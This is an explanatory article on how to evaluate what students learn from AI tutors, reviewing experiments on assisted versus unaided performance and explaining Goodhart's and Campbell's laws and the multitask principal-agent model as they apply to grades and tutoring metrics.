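# Evaluating what students learn from AI tutors: session summaries, teacher tools and the failure of simple metrics

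## What counts as learning when an AI tutor has helped?

Suppose a student hands in ten algebra problems, all correct, after working through them with an AI tutor. An AI tutor is software that helps students through conversation. It is built on a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text), and its makers usually instruct it to give hints instead of answers. The teacher can't tell from the ten correct solutions whether the student can solve equations like these alone, can solve them only with a hint at the step where she gets stuck, or kept asking until the tutor gave the step away.

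Evaluating what students learn from AI tutors means telling such histories apart, for one student or for thousands. Researchers borrow from the psychology of memory, the theory of educational testing and the experimental methods of medicine. The difficulty is older than AI, since students have always had help from parents, older siblings and friends who took the course last year. Language models make help easier to get and harder to spot in the finished work. *Generativism* (2026), a paper on theories of learning, uses this as an objection to behaviorism, which defines learning as a change in observable behavior. A learner with a language model can turn in an essay or a program that looks like the work of someone who understands the subject, even if the learner hasn't learned it.

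### Tutors, chatbots and older software

Many students use general chatbots as tutors, even though these chatbots answer whatever the user asks. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) draws on 14,637 replies that one such chatbot gave to 203 students in an introductory university course. Its only standing guidance on how to teach was the general instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

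An AI tutor can be the same model as an ordinary chatbot, with longer instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) presented a new ChatGPT setting as step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), a student who asks outright for the answer is reminded that working it out is a better way to learn. At launch, the setting consisted of custom instructions to existing models, and OpenAI accepted that this would bring "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations." So a teacher who hears that a student worked "with an AI tutor" still doesn't know how much help the student got, or whether the student also had an ordinary chatbot open in another window.

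*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most older tutoring software as, in essence, interactive problem sets that adapt to the student and give feedback and hints. A few systems, such as AutoTutor, could hold a conversation, but they were expensive to write. Language models removed much of that expense. Khan Academy's Khanmigo now tutors in math, science and the humanities, and a math tutor called Rori works through WhatsApp.

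The change matters for evaluation because a problem set records right and wrong answers, from which software can estimate which skills a student has mastered, while a conversation leaves a long transcript that somebody has to read. This has led to interest in session summaries, which are short accounts that an AI writes for the teacher, and in dashboards, which are screens that gather data about a class. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from a tutoring research group at Stanford University, puts tools that support the teacher in a separate category from general-purpose chatbots and tutors for students.

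### Learning and performance

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behavior that supports long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and temporary factors can raise or lower it. Either can occur without the other. Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of someone who rides the bus to work every day and learns the route, but doesn't show it until the morning she has to drive. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, scores well and later can't recall or apply the material.

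A theory that Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 explains the split with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, given the cues available. Storage strength is how firmly it is connected to everything else the person knows. A student's performance reflects only retrieval strength. At the end of a tutoring chat, almost everything on the screen is a cue, including the worked steps and the last problem, which was of the same type. In this theory, the more easily something comes to mind during practice, the less that practice adds to storage strength. If this carries over to AI tutors, which experiments would need to test, a hint that makes the next step obvious helps the student solve tonight's problem but does little for what they remember next month.

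A student who crams earns her score through her own work, even if she could repeat it only briefly. Assisted performance, meaning how well a student does while the AI is available, depends partly on the software. The teacher with the ten problems therefore has two reasons to doubt that they show learning, because the student had help and no time has passed. A quiz without devices ten minutes after the chat would remove the help but wouldn't show whether the learning lasts. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) separates assisted from later work by giving each tool two numbers, one for its effect on work done with the AI and one for its effect on a later exam without it. *StudentBench* (2026) measures how much real students gain from live AI tutoring by giving them an unaided test afterwards, which they take without AI or other help.

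Retention is what a student can still do after a delay, which for Pan and Bjork (2020) means weeks, months and years. In an invented example from the World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?*, a class averages 90% on a test the day the teacher presents a concept and 60% a week later, without review. Someone who saw only the first score would think the lesson had worked much better than it did.

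Transfer is using what one has learned on problems that differ from the ones one practiced. Suppose a student practiced equations like 3x + 5 = 20. Solving 5x − 4 = 2x + 11 requires a little transfer, because the unknown is now on both sides. Working out how far $20 goes in a taxi that charges $5 plus $3 a mile requires more. The algebra is identical to the practice problem, but the student has to recognize that the question involves an equation. Researchers distinguish between near and far transfer, though where one ends and the other begins is partly a judgment call.

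Most students will have AI at hand for the rest of their lives, so whether to test them without it depends on what the course is meant to teach. If the aim is to write reports with AI, then a report written with AI is the right thing to grade. The case for testing students without AI is stronger in algebra, because later courses assume they can solve equations, and a student who can't has trouble noticing when the software gets it wrong. OECD (2026) recommends that students develop knowledge and skills first without generative AI, then with educational AI tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. On that view, skill with AI builds on unaided skill, so a teacher needs to be able to measure unaided skill separately.

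### Why every measure is a stand-in

Nobody can observe learning directly, with or without AI. As the National Research Council wrote in *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), a standard work on educational testing, assessments offer no "direct pipeline into a student's mind." Teachers have to infer what students know from what they see them do. Every measure of learning is therefore a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for learning itself. Minutes spent with the tutor, problems completed, homework grades and final exams are all proxies. The final exam is a better one because inferring a student's knowledge from it takes fewer doubtful steps. Even so, a score on a good exam can shift with the choice of questions, their format, the timing or the student's health that day.

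The same book divides the inference into three parts: an idea of what knowing the subject consists of, a task that lets students show it, and a way of drawing a conclusion from their answers. In the algebra case, the task was ten equations with a tutor on call, and the usual way to interpret the result was to count correct answers. That rule made sense when the answers came mostly from the student. When a tutor supplies some of the steps, the count is still accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

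Testing specialists treat this as a question of validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of the American professional associations AERA, APA and NCME, defines validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, as Shepard (2016) explains. The same ten problems may therefore be good evidence that the student finished the assignment but poor evidence that she is ready for quadratic equations.

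Test scores typically mislead in two ways. The test can leave out part of what it is supposed to cover, as when it has ten nearly identical equations and no word problems. The score can also depend on something the test isn't meant to measure. For example, slow reading can lower a math score, and a tutor's hints can raise it.

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, want universities to treat outside help mainly as a question of validity, meaning whether a grade still supports the conclusion people draw from it. People disagree about what cheating is and when it is wrong, and lists of forbidden acts go out of date with each new tool, but universities can ask about validity without accusing anyone. This approach suits AI tutors well, since the student with the ten problems may have used the software exactly as her teacher told her to, and her homework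 is still weak evidence of what she learned.

### Who is asking, and what for

How much that weakness matters depends on the purpose of the assessment. Formative checks guide the next lesson, so they need detail. The National Research Council gives the example of a statistics teacher who needs to know that a student mixes up conditional and compound probability, not just that the student doesn't understand probability. Summative checks grade, rank or certify students, as an end-of-unit test or a course grade does. The chat behind the ten problems is close to useless as the basis for a grade, but it could help the teacher a good deal in planning the next lesson. If the student asked three times what to do with a minus sign, the teacher knows where to start tomorrow.

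The council warns that the more purposes a single assessment serves, the less well it serves each one, which is a reason not to use the same evidence for both purposes. A tutoring chat would probably have this problem, because a student who knows that the chat counts toward her grade has a reason to hide her trouble with minus signs. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

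The people who want evidence also want it for different reasons. A student has to decide whether to keep studying, but she also wants a good grade, and those interests can conflict. A teacher needs to plan lessons and has little time to read transcripts. A school or university wants to know whether the tutor is worth its price, and it also vouches for its graduates. For Dawson and his co-authors, the central issue is that an institution should know its graduates can do what it says they can.

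The vendor wants to sell the product or keep it in use. Brian Stone of Boise State University recalls an OpenAI vice president telling reporters at the launch of study mode that ChatGPT, when prompted to teach, "can significantly improve academic performance." He writes that any dedicated teacher would be right to wonder whether that is marketing. The claim may well be true, but "academic performance" can include work that students do with the AI open, and a school that buys a tutor presumably wants learning that lasts beyond the session.

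### How a trial measures learning

Comparing students who use a tutor with students who don't can't show whether the tutor causes learning, because the groups may have differed from the start. Keen students may use it more, or struggling ones may. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tutor by chance. With enough students, the groups are then similar on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the tutor probably caused the difference. The result also depends on what the control group, the students without the tutor, gets instead. It is much easier for a tutor to produce more learning than an hour of no teaching than to produce more than an hour with a human tutor.

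*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, after being randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI. All of them then took unaided tests, one immediately and one a week later. For the students with AI, the essays measured assisted performance. The immediate test measured what they could do without help, and the later one also measured retention.

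The researchers also proctored the sessions, meaning that someone supervised students to make sure they followed the rules. Without proctoring, researchers have to trust students not to get help on an "unaided" test, and the control group may use AI too. Supervision also has drawbacks. Companies sell remote proctoring software that watches students as they take a test at home, and Dawson and his co-authors point out that these firms benefit if cheating looks common. They add that a technology can reduce cheating and still make an assessment less valid, if it causes problems for some of the students who have to use it.

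Some trials assign whole classes, because students in one room share tools and talk to each other. Researchers then often compare everyone in the classes that got the tutor with everyone in the classes that didn't, including students who never opened it. This intention-to-treat comparison suits a school deciding whether to provide the tutor, but is less informative for a student who wants to know what would happen if she actually used it.

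Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. The effect is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the SD. Suppose the control group averages 70 points with an SD of 15, and the tutor group averages 73. The effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 58th percentile. In a selective class with an SD of only 6, the same three points would be an effect of 0.5 SD. A larger effect can therefore reflect a more uniform group of students rather than more learning.

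Such an effect is also an average across students. A tutor that raises unaided scores by 0.2 SD may help some students a lot and set others back, so a teacher looking at one student's ten correct answers still has to find out whether that student learned.

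## Does good work done with an AI show that the student has learned?

Good work done with an AI does not by itself show that the student has learned. Experiments that test students again without the AI have had mixed results, but students' performance with the AI has been a poor guide to their performance afterwards. In some experiments, one rose while the other fell.

### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments, which involved nearly a thousand students in Turkish high school math classes. Some practiced with a chat window that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Others practiced with a guarded tutor that ran on the same model but gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. A control group practiced without AI. Everyone then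 took an exam without AI in the same 90-minute session.

During practice, students with plain GPT-4 earned grades 48% higher than the control group's average, and students with the guarded tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the guarded group scored about the same. For example, if the control group had averaged 30 points out of 100 both in practice and on the exam, the plain GPT-4 group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and the guarded group about 68 in practice and 30 on the exam.

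Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using plain GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. The guarded tutor's result got less attention but matters more to a school considering buying one. Its students more than doubled their practice grades, but their exam results showed no more learning than those of students who had no AI. A likely reason is that a good hint does part of the work, such as choosing the formula, that students have to do themselves on the exam.

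The guardrails prevented most of the harm, as intended. The exam came right after practice, so it didn't measure whether the students with guardrails remembered more a month later. But someone who saw only the practice grades would have expected both tools to raise exam scores, and neither did.

### Knowing less or trying less

A student can do badly on an exam because she knows less or because she gives up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by giving people a button to skip a problem. Their 1,222 participants were adults in online experiments, not students in class.

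In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Just over half had an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so a participant who skipped a problem had decided not to try. On those three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

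Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that bar by copying its answers. The control group therefore lost far more of its weaker members. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in unaided scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be chance. So AI still lowered unaided scores under the better design, though by much less, and the evidence that it makes people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

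The researchers also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mostly got answers from it later solved 65% of the problems alone, well below the control group. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that asking for hints protects people's ability to solve problems alone, because participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had the assistant and didn't use it solved 89%, much more than the control group. They can't have learned fractions from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more diligent to begin with. The three easy problems in the screening test may not have picked this up.

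### Word problems, graph problems and a proctor

An experiment of 15 or 90 minutes can't show what happens when students have chatbots for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for long-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, math software that chooses problems to suit each student. More than four million students use it every year. ALEKS added no generative AI to its lessons or tests after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so if AI changed how students worked, they must have used it outside ALEKS. The records don't show which students used AI, but they allow a comparison between two kinds of problem.

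A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. For graph problems in ALEKS, students have to read a plot and move things around on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students had started using chatbots to do their practice, they should have become faster at word problems but not at graph problems.

To measure this, Rismanchian and colleagues took 3.2 million records of students learning a topic and estimated, for each topic in each quarter of the year:

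average log(time) = topic + quarter + β × W × Q

Here W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and Q is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release (0 before it). The topic term accounts for some topics always taking longer than others. The quarter term accounts for anything that sped up or slowed down all problems at once, such as a software redesign. β is the change per quarter in time on word problems relative to graph problems. Among college students it was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8% a quarter, which compounds to 26.9% over 11 quarters. The relative time fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle schoolers, and barely changed among fifth graders. This fits the idea that older students do more of their work alone, with access to a chatbot.

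Students may be studying less because they have become more efficient. The researchers checked this using the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 U.S. colleges use to decide which math course a new student can start in. Some students take it with a proctor in a testing center, and others take it remotely with nobody watching. Across 12.2 million response times, unproctored students sped up on word problems by 11.6% relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release, while proctored students didn't speed up. If students had become more efficient at word problems, the proctored students should have sped up too.

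Finally, Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether the answers were right. They used only the one question in 30 that the software assigns at random, because it picks the others based on how the student is doing, which would distort a comparison over the years. Over the 11 quarters, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in proctored tests and rose by 85% in unproctored tests.

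Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall in the odds is not a fall of 25 percentage points. Suppose 60% of students used to get a word problem right. The odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting them by 25% gives 1.125, which means about 53% now get it right. Raising them by 85% gives about 2.8, which means about 74% do. A college that looked only at unproctored results would think its new students had become much better at word problems, when the proctored results suggest they had become worse.

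This reversal is the study's best evidence that AI was involved. A change in the curriculum, a weaker generation of students or a new version of the software might change scores on word problems, but would be unlikely to lower them in the testing center and raise them everywhere else. A chatbot that students can use only when nobody is watching would raise their unproctored scores.

The evidence that AI caused the fall in the *proctored* scores is less direct. Proctored scores would also have fallen and unproctored scores risen if students had become worse at word problems for an unrelated reason, such as reading less, and many of those who took the test unproctored had used chatbots during it. The drop in study time makes the AI explanation more likely, because it suggests that students also used chatbots while practicing. But the study-time records and the placement tests come from different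 groups of students, so Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't follow one student from copied homework to a wrong answer in the testing center. The estimate for proctored scores is also imprecise. It is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, although the results are unfavorable to homework on ALEKS. The method may also be hard to repeat, because newer AI systems can read images and control a browser, so graph problems are becoming a less reliable comparison.

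### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

ALEKS couldn't show which students used AI. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used students' own reports. They worked with the education bureau of a county in central China, which surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in June 2025 about when they had first used AI. The bureau also supplied up to three years of homework scores, homework times and exam results. Reported use rose from almost none of the students in 2022 to about 80% by the time of the survey.

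Because students started using AI at different times, the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. For each student who started, they took the change in scores since the month before they started and subtracted the change over the same period among students who never did. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' scores equally, such as a harder exam. The method assumes that the two groups' scores would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is plausible here because they had been almost identical before.

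Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were up 18% and their time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down 20%. Losses on the high school and college entrance exams built up more slowly, reaching 24% and 18% after about two years, presumably because those exams cover several years of material. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought these students were improving.

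The fall in monthly exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The effect looks suspiciously large partly because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students. Measured against the spread of scores in a single subject, the effect is about half as large. As a percentage, the fall is close to the 17% in the Turkish trial.

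Something else may have caused both the AI use and the fall. A student whose parent leaves home, to take an example from the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, might start using AI and fall behind for that reason. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who weren't using AI lost 20% or more over six months, so shocks like this can't explain most of the fall, though they may explain some of it. Students also reported for themselves when they started using AI. Teachers asked them to look up when they had registered for their AI apps, but nobody checked the dates. Such reports can be wrong, as in an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, described by Rismanchian and colleagues, where more than half of those who clearly used AI for their coursework denied it.

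About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, scored well on it and did badly on exams. The researchers infer that AI was doing the homework. The AI users who kept spending about as long as other students lost little, but there were few of them. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay that argues against students using AI, cites Strömberg as saying that only four of the students who had used it for more than five months ever spent more than 65 minutes on their homework, which is roughly the average for students without AI.

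### An experiment in which AI helped

In the retention experiment mentioned earlier, Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. Their 211 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in half the rooms could use any AI, without guardrails, and had ChatGPT already open. Students in the other rooms were not allowed to use AI. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so.

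The control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on the unaided test right afterwards, and the group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). On a surprise test a week later, the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The later result is less certain (p = 0.068, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time), but rule-breaking didn't affect it, because nobody broke the rules on that test. On the immediate test, more students broke the rules in the AI rooms than in the control rooms, for instance by using outside help, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 SD.

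Graders rated the essays written with access to AI 0.34 SD better than those written without it, which could reflect the AI's writing, the students' knowledge or both. But when everyone wrote another essay without AI a week later, the AI group's essays were still 0.24 SD better. So in this experiment, the group that handed in better work had also learned more on average.

This doesn't make the essay good evidence of what any one student learned. From the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users into 61% who worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, 9% who had it do the work for them, and 27% who did both. The students who had the AI write for them handed in highly rated essays in the first session, but a week later, without AI, their advantage was gone. A teacher who saw only the first essay would have praised these students too. There were probably fewer than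 ten of them, so the comparison is suggestive at best. They also chose how to use the AI, as did the people who asked for hints about fractions.

### Why the results disagree

One difference between the studies is whether finishing early gave students free time. AI can change both how much students learn per minute and how many minutes they study, and Contractor and Reyes designed their experiment to isolate learning per minute. Students who finished early had to stay in the room, and both groups spent about the same time on average. Students with AI wrote a little less and spent more of their time reading and searching. In the Chinese county, a student who finished the homework in 45 minutes had the rest of the evening free. Both results can be true, because AI may help students learn more per minute while also leading them to study for less time.

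Supervision and incentives matter too. At Middlebury, two proctors watched each room, and students had put their phones away. Students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for the essay, so they had a reason to learn the material and not just produce the text. A teenager doing homework alone has much less reason to learn it, particularly if the homework counts toward a grade and the test isn't until next month.

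But time and supervision can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students also worked in sessions of fixed length, and plain GPT-4 still lowered their exam scores. What students asked the AI for, and how easily they could get it, also seem to matter. At Middlebury, 56% of the students who were allowed AI asked it to explain concepts, and 29% asked it to draft text. In the Turkish trial, according to Strömberg and colleagues, the researchers had loaded the practice questions into the AI in advance, so getting an answer took almost no effort. The same was true of the fraction problems. The type of task may matter too. Someone who knows nothing about gene editing first needs an explanation, which ChatGPT is good at giving, while someone learning to solve equations needs practice, which they lose if a chatbot solves the equations for them. None of these experiments varied the task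 to test this, and Liu and colleagues found a similar drop in reading comprehension, so the difference isn't simply between math and other subjects.

There is similar evidence from outside school. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults solved puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello with an AI that had access to the best next move, then solved similar puzzles alone. People who thought out loud to the AI tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These are only correlations, and people who can put their reasoning into words may simply be better at puzzles. Still, the results suggest that a teacher could learn something from a transcript that the finished work can't show.

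### The Stanford reviews

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, could help make sense of these mixed results, but many of those on AI in education have been bad. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of them. All 39 found that AI helped, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) is a March 2026 review by the SCALE Initiative, an education research group at Stanford University. It included only 20 of more than 800 papers because the rest lacked strong evidence of cause and effect. The review concluded that AI improves students' work while they have it, but has mixed effects once they don't. SCALE's update of November 10, 2026 brought the total to 52 papers, of which 42 cover tools for students.

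In that update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues divide students' use of AI into learning support, such as asking for explanations or feedback, and producing work, such as having it draft an essay or complete homework. Using AI to produce work can make students do worse later without it. The reviewers count the ALEKS study as evidence for this, along with an experiment in which Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test. Learning support looks better. Several experiments found gains right after the session, though others found no advantage over ordinary study materials or practice software. Walker and colleagues think the way students used AI may explain why the Middlebury and Turkish results differ, but they add that nobody has shown this.

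The 52 papers also don't settle whether hints are better than answers. The Turkish trial favors hints. But in an experiment with 199 U.S. college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. The reviewers suggest that the quality of the help may matter more than whether it includes the answer, since teachers supplied the guidance in the Turkish trial and an AI generated it in the American one. Students' own impressions don't settle the matter either, because in several experiments they enjoyed working with AI more, or found it easier, without learning more.

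Most of the new experiments took place in colleges, and only five of the new studies of students come from U.S. K-12 schools. In some of the U.S. studies, gains lasted from three days to a week, but a trial in U.S. middle schools found no clear overall gain on a delayed test. No study in the review shows whether gains last much longer. Walker and colleagues advise schools to test each tool in their own classrooms and check how students do on later work without it.

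## Why does a measure go wrong once people are rewarded for it?

A measure goes wrong when people have a reason to raise it and a way to do so without improving what it is meant to measure. Homework scores in the Chinese county were once a usable sign of learning, because for most students the easiest way to get the problems right was to learn how to solve them. AI gave students an easier way. Two researchers described the general problem in the 1970s, one of them while writing about money.

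### From central banks to examinations

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation. They couldn't set it directly, so they set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most closely in the past. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, the British economist Charles Goodhart writes that the oil shock and high inflation of those years would have disturbed any such relationship, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to happen to the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

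Goodhart made his remark at a 1975 conference in Sydney, in a paper on Britain's troubled new monetary policy of 1971. The paper was later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). Any statistical regularity, he said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He meant this as a throwaway line, based on a few observations rather than a deeper theory. In an encyclopedia entry, he gives two reasons why it holds. People change their behavior when someone uses a number to control them. The authorities also want to show that they have met their target, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. For example, a principal who has promised higher quiz scores has little reason to ask how the scores went up.

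The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by studying government programs. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more damage it is likely to do to the activity it was supposed to track. School tests were among his examples. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling children and earned more when the children's test scores rose. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost their value once the scores became the goal.

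Goodhart's claim is that a number stops predicting what it used to predict. Campbell's includes this and adds that the thing being measured gets worse. Another of Campbell's examples comes from police work. Some cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist who studied this thought some of those confessions were false. The practice made the crime statistics less accurate and the sentences less just.

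Rewarding test scores can also harm teaching even when the scores still rank students accurately. Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, imagines in Education Next that every school spends three weeks each spring on test practice that raises scores but builds few lasting skills. Because all the schools do it, the better students and schools still get the better scores, and scores correlate with achievement as closely as before. The students have still lost three weeks of teaching, which is the kind of harm Campbell's second warning describes.

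Most people know the idea in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from a passage on examinations in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. Her next sentence, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reprints, adds that exam results distinguish less well between students as good results come to be expected. Strathern's version is easy to remember but stronger than either original. "Ceases" suggests that a measure is either good or useless, whereas Campbell's "the more" allows for a number that is somewhat distorted but still useful, which is the usual situation in a school.

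### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider someone who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and so favors whatever scores high on the proxy. They separate four ways this can go wrong, and a teacher would need a different remedy for each.

The simplest mechanism, which they call regressional, needs no bad behavior at all. A test score is partly knowledge and partly luck, such as which questions came up or how well the student slept. Anyone who picks the highest scorers therefore picks students who know a lot and students who were lucky. Testing specialists describe the share of luck through reliability, the fraction of the variance in scores (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from real differences between students. If scores and luck both follow bell curves, then:

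expected true level = class average + reliability × (score − class average)

Suppose the class average is 60, the reliability is 0.8 and a student scores 80. Her score is 20 points above average, but her expected true level is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points above it, or 76. The other four points are probably luck, so a 76 on the next test wouldn't mean she had slipped.

The same arithmetic applies to the lowest-scoring students, and Campbell saw how a program could exploit it. If a remedial program admits only students who scored 20 points below average, their expected score on a second test is 16 below, so they appear to gain four points even if the program teaches them nothing. A school district that pilots ten AI tutors and buys the one with the largest gain should likewise expect a smaller gain next year. The district may still have made the best choice, since a larger gain is better evidence of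 a good tutor than a smaller one, but it will have overestimated how much the tutor helps.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this doesn't feel like something Goodhart's original law was talking about. That seems right, since nobody in the example is responding to pressure. But luck still harms decisions made from scores, and it is the only mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any imperfect measure.

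The harm from rewarding a measure depends on the kind of error in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is weak. When huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can move in opposite directions among the top scores. An unsupervised quiz can behave similarly. Luck moves most students' scores by a few points, but a few students copy every answer from a chatbot and gain 50. Higher scores still go with more knowledge across the whole class, but a student with 100 may well know less than a student with 92.

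The second mechanism, extremal failure, happens when a proxy moves outside the range in which people checked it. Suppose a teacher notices that among children who read aloud at 60 to 120 words a minute, the faster readers understand more of the text. She starts praising speed, and soon some children read 200 words a minute. She has no evidence about readers that fast, and even without cheating, they may be ignoring the punctuation and the meaning. Measuring instruments can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, and an easy test fails in a similar way when everyone above a certain level gets full marks.

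A measure goes wrong when people mistake a correlation for a cause. In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who asked the AI for hints did better alone than people who asked for answers. Suppose a school therefore required every student to ask the tutor for three hints per session. The number of hints would go up. But if careful students ask for hints because they are careful, the rule would make nobody more careful, and teachers could no longer use the number of hints to tell who is careful, as they could have if the school had only observed it.

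A teacher can cause this failure even when she understands the situation perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores are usually correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains all her students in test-taking, they differ less in that skill, and a score on one test becomes a worse predictor of the score on the other.

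Most people mean this last mechanism when they mention Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial, although the people involved need only have their own aims and needn't be hostile. A teacher who gives participation marks for each question students ask the AI tutor will soon see transcripts full of trivial questions. In a similar story, possibly a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Campbell describes Soviet factories making the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set targets by number.

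People can game a measure even when no one has explicitly offered a reward for it. If a company knows that a district will buy whichever tutor shows the highest practice scores, it can make the practice problems easier. The district never offered to pay for easy problems, but its way of choosing favors them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. It does overlap with the others, because someone who aims at a measure can exploit luck, extreme values or a mistaken theory of causes. The label is still useful to a teacher because it identifies a problem that better statistics won't fix. For example, counting students' questions more carefully won't help if they are padding their transcripts.

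### What happens to the tasks nobody measures

A strong reward can make even an honest teacher with an accurate test do worse, and economists have a model of why. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking to drill the basic skills on the test. Older models treated a job as a single task, so a reward could only change how hard people worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has several tasks, so a reward also changes how people divide their attention among them.

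In the simplest case, a teacher splits her effort between two equally demanding tasks, say algebra practice and writing. Her employer can't watch her, so it pays a salary plus a bonus for each point on whatever it can measure. Suppose an algebra lesson raises the test result by one point, the bonus is $10 a point, and nobody measures writing. Each lesson she spends on writing instead of algebra then costs her $10. She may still teach some writing because she thinks it matters, but a $20 bonus would double the amount she gives up.

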